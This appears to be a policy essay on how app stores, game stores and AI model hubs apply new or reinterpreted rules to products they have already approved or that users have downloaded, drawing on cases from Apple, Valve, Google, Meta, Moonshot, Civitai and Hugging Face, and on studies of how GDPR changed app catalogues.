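Valve's new rule banned games built on blockchain technology that issue cryptocurrencies or NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item), or let players exchange them. The makers of Age of Rust said Valve objected to items with real-world value. That was hard to accept because Valve runs its own market, where players pay for decorative weapon skins in its game Counter-Strike. Gabe Newell, who runs Valve, later gave fraud as a reason, and said that about half of the bitcoin payments Steam once accepted had been fraudulent. Blockchain firms and the campaign group Fight for the Future asked Valve to reconsider, but it kept the ban and never said how many games it removed.

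In June 2026, Apple changed its App Store guidelines for crowded categories such as flashlights and fortune telling. It had previously said only that it would reject new apps in these categories. It now says it may also remove apps it has already accepted "if they are not updated, improved, or do not attract customers." MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* prints both versions.

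Unlike Apple's process for outdated apps, the new sentence includes no thresholds or time to respond, so the owner of a finished flashlight app can't tell when the app is at risk.

### Old rules, new readings

Reinterpretation is harder for developers to see coming, because the text they would check hasn't changed, or changed long before anyone enforced it.

Several apps that let parents limit their children's phone use relied on mobile device management, a technology that employers use to control staff phones. Apple had approved these apps for years. In 2018 it announced its own feature for limiting phone use, Screen Time. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that, over the previous year, Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps.

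Apple replied the next day that the technology gave these developers access to a child's location, app use, email accounts and browsing history. It said it had updated its guidelines in mid-2017 and had given developers 30 days to submit a compliant version once it found a violation. By Apple's account, then, it was enforcing a written rule late. The developers answered that Apple had kept approving their apps in the meantime, and two of them, Kidslox and Qustodio, complained to the European Commission.

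Apple's privacy concern was real, but its next step suggests that removal wasn't the only answer. In June 2019 it changed its guidelines to let approved parental-control companies use device management if they didn't sell or share the data, a condition it could have set before removing anyone. Russia's competition authority later found that Apple had abused its market position by the way it treated a parental-control app from the security firm Kaspersky, and fined it about $12 million in 2021.

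In June 2020 Apple approved Hey, an email app from the software company Basecamp, and then rejected a bug-fix update. Customers paid for Hey on Basecamp's website, and Apple insisted that the app also offer a subscription through Apple's payment system, which would have given Apple a commission of up to 30 percent. Basecamp got no notice, and pointed out that it had sold its other software this way for years. Apple told the news site Protocol that its mistake was approving the app.

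Within two weeks Basecamp added a free temporary email address so that the app did something for people who hadn't paid, and Apple accepted the change. That September Apple exempted free companion apps for paid web services, including email, from the payment rule.

Apple also promised to stop holding back bug fixes for existing apps over guideline violations, except legal ones. MacRumors' *Apple Confirms New App Store Policies on Bug Fix Updates* (2020) reported that the promise took effect on 31 August and developers would instead fix the violation in their next submission. This postpones the dispute by one update, but doesn't help a developer who thinks there is no violation to fix.

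**Visual novels on Steam.** In May 2018 Valve emailed the developers of several visual novels (illustrated games that players mostly read) and similar games with sexual content, saying the games broke its rules on pornography. It gave them about two weeks to remove the content or have their games taken down from Steam. One of the games, HuniePop, had been on Steam since 2015, and its developer had already toned it down for the store. Other developers said they had cleared their content with Valve before release.

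Valve withdrew the warnings within days, apologised and said it would review the games again. In June it announced that it would accept all games except those that were illegal or "straight up trolling".

The 2026 disputes concern "vibe coding" apps, in which a user describes a program in ordinary words and an AI model writes it. Apple's guideline 2.5.2 prohibits apps from downloading or running code that changes their own features or those of other apps. Apple wrote the rule to keep the app on a customer's phone the same as the one it reviewed.

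MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reported in March that Apple was refusing updates to two vibe coding apps, Replit and Vibecode. Apple said it had no rule against vibe coding and was applying a long-standing guideline. Some developers suspected another motive, since these apps compete with Apple's own programming tool, Xcode, and let people make software that never goes through the App Store.

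A third app, Anything, fared worst. Apple accepted it in November 2025, blocked its updates from December and removed it on 26 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). It came back on 3 April and disappeared again within days. AppleInsider could find no stated reason for the second disappearance (*Vibe coding app's victory lap cut very short by the App Store*). In 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*, the developers said Apple had rejected four technical fixes, each designed around what it had told them.

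Apple's concern is reasonable, because an app that can display any program a user asks for could show things that no reviewer has checked. But Apple doesn't seem to have applied the guideline consistently. In mid-March, Replit reportedly expected approval if it opened generated apps in an outside browser instead of inside its own app. Apple blocked the last update to the app Anything before its removal, even though that update moved previews to a web browser. The two cases may have differed technically, but Apple never publicly explained a difference.

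iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a lie and said he would go to court. Replit partly blamed the block for its fall from first to third among Apple's free developer tools. Apple later approved a Replit update, the first in four months, and Masad said the companies had "worked things out". AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* notes that Apple hasn't said what changed, so other developers still don't know what rule to follow.

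### Pressure from outside the store

In July 2025 Valve added a rule against content that may violate the standards of its payment processors or the related card networks and banks, "in particular, certain kinds of adult only content." Games began to disappear from Steam immediately, many of them with incest themes. Valve published no total, and press counts, mostly based on the tracking site SteamDB, ranged from dozens to several hundred.

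Valve said it had to protect customers' ability to pay for everything else on Steam. It offered the affected developers credit towards the fee for listing another game. The campaign group Collective Shout had been urging payment companies to act over games depicting rape and incest.

Developers objected that they could learn almost nothing about what was allowed from a rule that referred to other companies' standards. Mastercard then said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions. Valve said Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks, which had rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games and cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that damage its brand. Both statements can be true, but they left developers with no company that would admit to making the decision. Civitai, the site for sharing image models, faced similar pressure from payment companies that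 year.

Publicity can also push a store to act, usually against products its rules already ban. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found that searches for "nudify" and "undress" in the Apple and Google stores led to apps that make sexualised images of people without their consent (Bloomberg, *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them*, 2026). In August, Apple removed another such app that had been advertising on Meta's platforms (Mendes, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*, 2026). These developers have no good claim to notice, because the ban predated their apps.

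| Case | Warning | Products affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual novels (Steam, 2018) | About two weeks | Several known | Valve withdrew the warnings |
| Screen-time apps (Apple, 2018–19) | 30 days, according to Apple | At least 11 of the top 17 | Apple allowed the technology again, with conditions |
| Hey (Apple, 2020) | None | One | Apple accepted a workaround, then wrote an exemption |
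| Blockchain games (Steam, 2021) | None announced | Valve gave no count | Valve kept the ban |
| Adult games (Steam, 2025) | None announced | Dozens to several hundred | Valve kept the rule and credited fees |
| Code-generating apps (Apple, 2025–26) | Blocked updates | Replit, Vibecode, Anything and others | Apple approved a Replit update and removed Anything twice |

The stores backed down only in disputes over a new interpretation of an existing rule. That could be chance, since these are only six cases, all of them famous. But the pattern makes sense, because a developer disputing a new interpretation can embarrass the store by pointing to its past approvals, while a developer disputing a new rule can only argue that the rule is bad.

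### A plan before removal

Apple's guideline 1.2, which it applies to both nudify apps and social networks, covers what users post or create inside an app. In April 2026, the *App Review Guidelines* required such apps to filter objectionable material, handle reports, block abusive users and publish contact details. Apple added that apps that ended up being used mainly for pornography, threats or bullying "may be removed without notice". The guideline barely addressed the much more common case of a mostly decent app with some bad content.

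ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' policies, captured a new version of Apple's guideline on 9 June. If Apple finds content that breaks the guideline, it now asks the developer to remove the content and provide a plan for complying better. Depending on the answer, Apple may take the app down until the developer can demonstrate improvements. For egregious or repeated behaviour, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer from its developer programme.

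Suppose a photo-sharing app with two million users is found to hold a few hundred AI-generated nudes of real people. Removing the app would take it away from people who use it only for holiday pictures, and deleting only the images Apple found would not improve the developer's moderation. A plan to, say, scan uploads and answer reports within a day deals with the cause. Such a plan suits apps whose problem is moderation much better than it would have suited Hey, where Apple objected to the design itself.

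Apple doesn't specify a number of days for the plan or say what a good one contains, so two developers with the same problem could get very different treatment.

In October Apple revised the guideline again, naming AI content creation apps and nonconsensual intimate imagery. Apple's developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, describes this as a duty to "proactively prevent and remove" such images. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found that this summary doesn't match the guideline. The guideline names the imagery as one of the problems such apps present, but its list of required safeguards is essentially unchanged. Developers would get different impressions from the two documents about whether filtering uploads is enough.

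### Should approval bind the store?

Developers have a strong case that a store should stand by its past approvals. They hire people and sign up customers relying on an approval, and nobody but the store can tell them what the rules mean in practice. Apple's guidelines are openly vague in places. On offensive content, the April version quoted a judge's line, "I'll know it when I see it". If reviewers' decisions are the only guide to a vague rule, a store that disowns those decisions leaves developers with no guide. This is more worrying when the store sells a rival product or, as with Hey, would collect a commission under its new interpretation.

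The stores answer that reviewers miss things. Apple accepted roughly 7 million submissions in 2025. If one in 200 of those should have been rejected, its reviewers made 35,000 mistakes, and binding approvals would make them all permanent. Harm can also emerge after approval, as it did with apps that passed review and then turned to nudification. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains that posed as language tutors and workout coaches. When someone installed one of the apps, a server determined whether that person would see the harmless or the explicit version.

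How strongly an approval suggests that a store allowed a feature depends on whether the reviewer could see it. Suppose a feature is plainly visible and reviewers object to a breach half the time. A forbidden feature would then pass ten reviews in a row about once in a thousand times, so ten approvals are very good evidence that the store allowed it. If a server hides the feature from reviewers, they cannot object to it, and ten approvals are no evidence that the store allowed it.

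The calculation assumes that each review is independent, which favors the developer's case. Reviewers who share a checklist will miss the same things, so ten approvals may be little more evidence than one. Even so, the features in the Apple disputes were hard to overlook. Hey opened on a sign-in screen with no way to subscribe, and previewing generated apps was a large part of what the Anything app did.

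Even clear evidence that a store once allowed something doesn't mean the store must keep allowing it. In a comparable legal case, New York City mistakenly gave a developer a permit for a 31-storey building on a Manhattan street where the zoning allowed 19. The state's highest court held in *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988) that the error didn't bind the city, and the owner had to remove the top 12 floors. The court was concerned that officials' mistakes would otherwise override rules that protect other people, and the same concern applies to a store's users.

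American law gives more protection against penalties. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out findings against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the FCC had adopted its stricter interpretation only after the broadcasts. An earlier ruling in the same dispute had allowed the FCC to change its policy, but required it to give fuller reasons when people have relied heavily on the old one.

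A sensible rule for stores follows from these two cases. Approval shouldn't guarantee that a product can stay in the store, but when a store has repeatedly approved a visible feature, it should treat a new interpretation of its rules as a new rule. The developer would get a written explanation and a grace period, could publish fixes during that period, and would face no penalty for the time when the store was approving the feature. Apple's 30-day period for screen-time apps came close to this, but its treatment of Hey didn't. These protections wouldn't cover hidden features or anything that does serious harm during the grace period.

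Having to wait a few weeks before enforcing rules against an app that had passed review seems too small a burden to change many reviewers' decisions. Stores could still object that reviewers would become more cautious about doubtful apps, which would hurt newcomers with unusual ideas.

### Appeals

An Apple developer who disagrees with a rejection or a removal can appeal to the App Review Board, which is part of Apple. Since August 2020, developers have also been able to challenge a guideline itself. Apple's transparency report for 2022 lists a little over 18,000 appeals against removals and about 600 restored apps, or roughly one in thirty. Many of the appealed apps were probably fraudulent, so this rate is a poor guide to an honest developer's chances.

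A sanction can also prevent a developer from submitting the fixes that would support its appeal. In an undated post on Apple's developer forum, *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a developer facing the loss of its account said it had found risky templates that users had uploaded. It admitted that its moderation had been too weak, denied hiding anything, and had already expanded its list of banned search terms. But some of its fixes needed a new version of the app, and Apple had blocked it from submitting one. Apple could let such a developer submit a version for only the Board to review, without publishing it.

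Basecamp lost its appeal to Apple's App Review Board, then won after a week of bad publicity for Apple just before the company's annual developer conference. Valve backed down in 2018 after the visual-novel makers went public. Anything's developers say they kept quiet through months of rejections and their first removal without getting a lasting resolution. Successful quiet appeals don't make the news, so these cases exaggerate the value of a public fight, but a developer with no audience still has reason to worry.

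EU law gives developers somewhat more recourse. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they remove or restrict something, and forbids them to decide those complaints by software alone. A developer can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though that body can't impose a binding settlement. Neither route would have helped much with the games Valve removed in 2025, because Valve had already argued for its old policy with the payment processors and lost.

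## Copies already in use: delisting, disabling and downloaded model weights

Delisting a product affects only who can get it from then on. The store owner's control over copies people already have depends on whose software and servers those copies need.

### Delisted but still working

Apple lets existing users keep an outdated app after delisting it, and in November 2019 it was almost as lenient with apps it considered harmful. According to CBS News' *Apple Removes More Than 100 Vaping Apps From App Store*, Apple removed 181 vaping-related apps, including shops, games, news apps and social networks. These were about one in 10,000 of the apps in the store. Apple cited lung injuries and an epidemic of vaping among young people, and American health officials had by then confirmed 42 deaths. It had stopped approving new vaping apps in June. But people who already had one of the removed apps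 could keep using it and transfer it to a new phone.

Leaving installed copies working was less inconsistent with the company's talk of a public health crisis than it looks. Much of the worry was about apps attracting new and often young users, which delisting prevents. Other apps controlled the vaping device itself. The study *Vaping-Related Mobile Apps Available in the Google Play Store* notes that the ban might reduce young people's exposure but also deprive adults of information and of control over their devices. Disabling the installed copies would have taken that control away from people who had already paid for the hardware.

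The trade site Vaping360 pointed out that the developers could no longer update the apps either, so a later version of iOS might break them. Without updates, an app left on people's phones becomes less safe and less useful each year, even if Apple does nothing more.

Delisting reduces use slowly. Suppose an app has a million users, and each month 5 percent of them stop using it and the same number of new people install it. If the store delists it, nobody replaces those who leave. Use in the first year then falls from 12 million user-months (one user-month is one person using the app for one month) to about 9.2 million, a cut of less than a quarter, and about 540,000 people still use it at the end of the year. A store that wants to stop a serious harm quickly has to deal with the installed copies.

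### What a Steam library guarantees

People who buy a game on Steam get a licence to play it, which may be a little less than they expect. Steam has told buyers this at checkout since October 2024, shortly before a Californian law began requiring sellers of digital goods to be clear about what they are selling. Valve still nearly always leaves delisted games in buyers' libraries, and buyers can reinstall them on a new computer.

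The exceptions mostly involve games that need a server. Order of War: Challenge, which people could play only online, disappeared from buyers' libraries in 2013 after its publisher closed the servers. Ubisoft's racing game The Crew stopped working in 2024, even for people who played alone, because it had to connect to servers that Ubisoft shut down.

A publisher can also change a game that people have already bought. In 2018 Rockstar removed songs from Grand Theft Auto IV because its licences for the music had expired. The update also reached copies sold years earlier, so those buyers kept the game but lost the songs.

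### When the operating system stops running an app

Apple went further with 32-bit apps, which were built for older iPhone processors. It began refusing new apps without a 64-bit version in February 2015, and updates without one that June. In September 2017 it released iOS 11, which would not launch 32-bit apps. Earlier that year, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 187,000 apps, or 8 percent of the store, were still 32-bit.

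Flappy Bird's maker withdrew the game from the App Store in February 2014, at the height of its popularity. It kept working for people who already had it until they installed iOS 11, which came out three and a half years later.

Apple wanted to stop carrying the extra system code these apps needed, much as Google later wanted to delete the code for Manifest V2. Nobody had accused the apps of doing harm. A developer who still had the source code could often fix the problem in days, but users could keep using an abandoned app only by staying on iOS 10 and missing later security fixes. Apple had at least given developers more than two and a half years' notice, and late versions of iOS 10 warned users which apps would stop working.

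### How Play Protect reaches an installed app

Google can disable a single Android app without changing the operating system. Play Protect, the security service built into most Android phones, scans every app on a phone once a day and compares it with what Google knows about harmful software. The scan covers apps from any source, according to Google's *On-device protections*, so Google can act against copies that its store never distributed.

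Play Protect's response depends on how harmful the app is. It may only notify the user and suggest removing the app. It disables less severe threats, which leaves the app and its data on the phone, and the user can turn the app back on. It deletes the most harmful apps automatically. Play Protect can still recognise some well-known malware when the phone is offline.

Users can also turn Play Protect off entirely, but they then lose its warnings about other apps. Engadget's *Before you disable Google Play Protect, here's what you need to know* reports Google's statement that the service blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps from outside the store in 2025. Fraudsters sometimes talk people into switching it off, so Google has made the setting unavailable during phone calls.

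Google designed Play Protect for harmful software, and most breaches of store policy don't involve any. If an app breaks a rule about its store listing, Google may remove it from Google Play while every installed copy keeps working. A developer whose app Play Protect has wrongly flagged can appeal to Google.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

An AI lab that hosts its own model can do more than Google can with Play Protect, because it can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once and users have no copy to turn back on. A lab that releases its model's weights can do much less. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Interconnected notes that anyone with enough computing power can now run the model without dealing with Moonshot. Moonshot has no equivalent of Play Protect's daily scan.

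Most people, though, don't have enough computing power to run these models themselves. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes. Meta's model Muse Spark Open, released in October, runs on desktop computers only if the owner links two top-end Apple machines, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). People therefore often use open weights through a company that runs them on its servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such companies, had open weights.

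These users depend on their provider, as users of any hosted model do. If it drops K3, they lose access until they find another provider. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering it on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, so another would be easy to find. The lab's best chance of influencing all those users is through its licence with the providers.

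### What Meta's licence can reach

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who uses the Llama 4 models to follow an acceptable use policy, which Meta publishes on a separate web page. Among other things, the policy forbids using the model to develop weapons, impersonate people without their consent or get around its safety measures. If someone breaches any of the agreement's conditions, Meta may end their licence, and they must then delete the model.

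Meta can't check whether everyone who has downloaded Llama follows the licence. It has a realistic chance of enforcing the licence against companies with public products, but almost none against someone running a downloaded copy at home. The companies are easier to find, partly because Meta requires them to display "Built with Llama".

Meta could argue that a tightened policy would apply to people who downloaded the model last year. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* both direct readers to a web address for "the most recent copy", so Meta could say that licensees agreed to follow whatever that page contained from then on.

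The argument would probably fail. The licence gives Meta no right to amend the terms, and neither policy states that a later version applies to earlier downloads. The natural reading is that the licensee accepted the policy as it stood at the time. California law governs the licence, and the federal appeals court covering California held in *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007) that a telephone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website. Customers had no duty to keep checking the page. A licensee who knew about a new policy and clearly accepted it could be bound by it.

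Whether Meta can change its acceptable use policy for models already downloaded matters because the policy does more than ban misuse. The Llama 4 policy withholds the licence for the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU, though people who only use a product containing those models are exempt. If Meta could rewrite the policy for old downloads, it could withdraw the licence from every firm in another country by editing a web page.

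A builder should keep a dated copy of the policy, because even its address can change. The copy of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* that comes with the weights gives an address for the policy on Meta's Llama website, while the version on Meta's developer site, *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), gives an address on the developer site.

New laws apply to old copies much more easily. Meta requires licensees to comply with applicable law, so a licensee who breaks a law passed in 2026 also breaches the licence they accepted in 2025.

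One term in the Llama 4 licence explicitly protects companies already using the model. A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. A company that passes 700 million later can keep using Llama 4 under the same terms.

### New terms for the next model

A lab that wants stricter rules can apply them to its next model and leave earlier downloads alone, as Moonshot did. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a licence that required only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. For K3, it requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. People who had downloaded K2 kept its easier terms.

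The K3 threshold can also start to apply to an existing user without a rule change. A start-up that sells access to K3 and earns $15 million this year and $25 million next year would need Moonshot's agreement once it passes $20 million. A company that outgrew Meta's limit after the release of Llama 4 would not need Meta's agreement.

Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026) points out that Moonshot counts a company's total revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, however little of it comes from Kimi. A cloud company with $10 billion in sales would therefore need an agreement before earning any revenue from K3. A company that uses K3 only internally doesn't need one.

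Licences for the other leading open-weight models varied widely in late 2026:

| Model | Released by | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | MIT, a standard open-source licence with very few conditions |
| Qwen 3.8, 27-billion-parameter version | Alibaba | Apache 2.0, another standard open-source licence |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba | Alibaba's own, with a revenue threshold |
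| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | MiniMax's own, with a revenue threshold of $20 million |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Moonshot's own, with a revenue threshold of $20 million for companies selling access to models |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Meta's own, with what it calls "limited commercial terms" |
| Ergo | Amazon | Amazon's own, which isn't open source |

Several labs have kept their smaller models under standard licences while restricting the largest. RedMonk (2026) describes this split at Alibaba. Meta did the same, releasing the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)) and the much larger Muse Spark Open under its own licence two months later. DeepSeek is an exception, since its flagship, V4-Pro, has a standard licence. MiniMax banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model but then loosened its terms. Amazon (2026) released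 Ergo, the newest of these models, on 1 December. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls its licence more generous than the name suggests.

The revenue thresholds are about who profits from hosting a model, and they don't reduce misuse by individuals. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has talked with companies including Microsoft about taking up to 30 percent of revenue. No rule in the table gives a lab technical power over a copy that someone has already downloaded.

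### Removing a model from the hub

An owner can also stop offering the weights. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until their developers pointed them elsewhere. Other users soon uploaded copies, which the licence allowed.

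In the same licence, the licensor reserved a right to restrict or update the model remotely and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It could not have exercised that right over a file on someone else's computer, so withdrawing the model mainly inconvenienced people who had not saved a copy.

### Civitai and models of real people

Many of the models on Civitai are LoRAs, small files that add one thing to a larger image model, such as a drawing style or a particular person's face. A LoRA is often a few hundred megabytes or less and runs on a good home computer. Anyone who has downloaded one can therefore keep using it without a provider, which makes recall much less practical than it is for K3.

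Civitai already banned sexual images of real people on its own site. But it hosted LoRAs of celebrities and private individuals, as well as models for making pornography, which users could download and combine on their own computers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 percent of the models depicted women.

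In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. It banned some sexual content, including depictions of incest, and hid content labelled with real people's names from its public feeds. Its card processor still stopped serving it in May. Civitai said this was because payment companies treat AI sites with adult content as high-risk even when the content is legal.

Later that month Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, also citing new American and European regulation. 404 Media, which had reported on such models for more than a year, described the ban as a major blow to the people making nonconsensual pornography. The ban covered models Civitai had already accepted under its old rules, because exempting them would have left up almost everything the ban was meant to remove.

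Users who had already downloaded the files kept them, and some began uploading them elsewhere. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, many under generic titles that didn't name the person depicted. That is about a seventh as many as the 35,000 the Oxford researchers counted, though the two counts cover different dates and sites.

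The ban still stopped people from finding a model of a particular actress's face with a simple search on the largest site, and many casual users will have given up. But anyone who knew where to ask could get the file, so the ban gave less protection to someone with a determined stalker.

### Hugging Face's takedowns

Hugging Face's rule is narrower than Civitai's. It prohibits sexual content used for harassment or made without the subject's explicit consent, but it doesn't ban every model of a real person. An actor can therefore publish a model of their own face. Anyone can report a model, and Hugging Face may ask the owner to change it, limit downloads to people it has approved, or disable the page.

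In 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a text model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on three years of posts from a notoriously racist message board. It then disabled downloads, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

Both companies apply their rules to existing models and differ mainly in how they find breaches. Civitai could remove a whole category without examining what each user did with it. Hugging Face has to decide whether the person depicted consented, and it relies heavily on reports. A woman can't report a model of herself if its page has a title like "test model" and no pictures. A hub could catch many of these copies by comparing each upload's digital fingerprint with those of files that other hubs have removed. An uploader could defeat an exact fingerprint by making a trivial change to the file, so hubs would need other checks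 too.

### When users should keep what they have

In the best-known case of a seller taking back copies, Amazon remotely deleted George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles in July 2009 because the edition's supplier didn't hold the rights. Amazon refunded the price, but a high-school student, Justin Gawronski, sued because the notes he had made for school no longer matched any text. In the settlement, Amazon agreed not to delete books from American customers' devices unless the customer consented or had received a refund, a court or regulator required it, or the deletion was needed to protect against harmful code.

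Those exceptions are a good starting point for app stores too, since they let a company act against malware but not take things back whenever its policies change. Stores should need a particularly good reason to disable something a person has paid for, keeps data in or uses to run other equipment. The vaping apps that controlled devices fit at least the last description, so Apple was right not to disable them.

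The user's claim is also strong when only the user is at risk. Someone who understands that an old app leaks its own password list, and wants it anyway, can reasonably ask for a warning and an option to turn the app back on. Play Protect handles less severe threats this way. The argument for an option is weaker if the user can't tell what the risk is, as with spyware posing as a torch app.

A user's claim to keep a copy is weakest when the harm falls on someone else. A person who installed an app to secretly track a partner's phone may value it highly, but the partner never agreed to the risk, and the most the installer could fairly ask for is a refund. The same applies to someone who downloaded a LoRA of a classmate to make nude images. Civitai cannot delete that copy, but if it could, it would be hard to name a legitimate interest that deletion would harm.

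For downloaded models, therefore, the law has to do some of what a store would do with an app. The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The ban applies wherever the person who made the images got the model. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would go further by making it a crime to possess an AI model optimised to create child sexual abuse images.

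Possession offences are easiest to justify for models with no lawful use. Most open weights are general-purpose, and the same file can help one person write software and another write malware. Punishing everyone who has a copy would be unreasonable, and recalling every copy is impossible, so the lab has to do most of its checking before release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, but anyone with the weights can often remove that training with enough effort by training the model further. The Llama 4 policy forbids removing safety training, which gives Meta a claim against a company that does so openly but little recourse against anyone else.

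## What compulsory compliance does to products and developers

A developer whose old product breaks a new rule can change the product, withdraw it, or do nothing and see what the store does. Stores publish few figures on how developers respond. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers who copied a store's catalogue at intervals and compared the copies, usually before and after a change in store rules, and in one large case a change in the law.

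### A privacy law and a million missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018, about two years after the EU passed it. It applied to existing apps as well as new ones, and to any developer handling the personal data of people in the EU.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million Google Play apps from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and had fallen by almost a million, or 32 percent, by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been disappearing before GDPR, compared with 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018.

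Launches of new apps also fell, by 47 percent. The study found new apps through Google's "similar apps" suggestions, often months after launch, so it based this figure on groups of apps compared at the same age. Otherwise, late discovery could have looked like a decline in launches.

Losing existing apps is different from losing new ones. Suppose compliance costs $5,000 per app. The developer of an existing app that earns $300 a year knows that it isn't worth the money and withdraws it. A developer with a new idea has to guess what it will earn, and some of those who give up would have succeeded. The figures fit this account. The third of apps that left around the start date had only about 3.3 percent of total usage, estimated from the number of new ratings each app received. But the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent.

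From this they estimate that the benefit people get from apps would eventually fall by about a third. They assume that the apps that never launched would have been as useful on average as the ones that did. But hits fell by less than launches, so developers must have had some idea which apps would succeed, and the true loss is probably smaller. The estimate also leaves out any gains in privacy.

Google searches for the law, comments on developer forums and edits to the law's Wikipedia page all peaked in the quarter it took effect, despite two years' notice. Most developers evidently don't start work when a rule is announced, contrary to the assumption in the earlier model of grace periods.

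### Did the developers leave, or did Google remove them?

Janßen and colleagues had no group of apps unaffected by the law. They found that 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, as did 38 to 50 percent of apps from each of six distant countries, such as Japan and India. The rates are similar, so either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the apps to disappear.

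*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) argues that Google, not the GDPR, was mostly responsible for the drop in the number of apps on Google Play. On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store in a single day. Developers are unlikely to have independently removed that many apps on the same day. Apple's App Store was also subject to the GDPR, but its app count hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2018.

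Their account of what Google was doing is weaker. They say it removed apps that missed a new minimum Android version, but the article they cite describes a requirement for new and updated apps, and Google didn't start hiding existing apps for this reason until November 2022. They also point to a purge of apps without privacy policies, which Google had threatened in early 2017. Because the app count held steady that year, they infer that the purge came in 2018. But Google said it took down more than 700,000 apps in 2017, when developers were adding about 200,000 a quarter, so a large purge could easily have left the total unchanged.

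The evidence that the law was responsible is stronger for new apps. By late 2018, launches had fallen by half on Apple's store as well, which Google's clean-up can't explain. The timing weakens this evidence, though, because iOS launches had already fallen by 29 percent in 2017, when Apple was removing clones and other low-quality apps, while Android launches rose by 17 percent (Price 2018).

Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German developers provides evidence that doesn't depend on app counts. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey covered developers still in business, so the true shares may be higher. The law clearly drove out some apps, but without Google's removal records, nobody can say how many of the million.

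### Google Play's smaller catalogue

The number of apps fell even more in 2024 and 2025, and this time the main suspected cause was a store rule. According to Android Authority's *Millions of Android apps have disappeared from the Play Store this year* (2025), Appfigures counted about 3.4 million Google Play apps at the start of 2024 and 1.8 million by the end of April 2025, a drop of 47 percent. Apple's store grew slightly over the same period.

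In July 2024 Google announced a stricter minimum-quality rule, which took effect that August. Google already banned apps that crashed or wouldn't open, and the new rule also banned apps with "limited functionality and content", such as those that only displayed a PDF or a single wallpaper. An app that had done what its listing promised since 2015 could therefore break the rule without any change to its code.

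Google said the tougher rule played a big part in the decline, along with developer verification, more human review and the testing requirement for new personal accounts. The testing requirement can't have removed any apps already in the store. The EU's trader rule is another possible cause, but Apple faced it too and its worldwide app count still rose.

The timing is a bigger problem for Google's explanation. Statista's *Growth of available mobile apps in the Google Play Store worldwide*, which also uses Appfigures data, shows the catalogue shrinking by 18 percent in the first quarter of 2024, months before Google announced the rule. With a starting catalogue of 3.4 million, that is about 600,000 apps, or more than a third of the whole fall. Google may have begun an unannounced clean-up, or many of the apps may have been duplicates or spam that it could remove under older rules. Neither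 Google nor Appfigures has explained the early drop.
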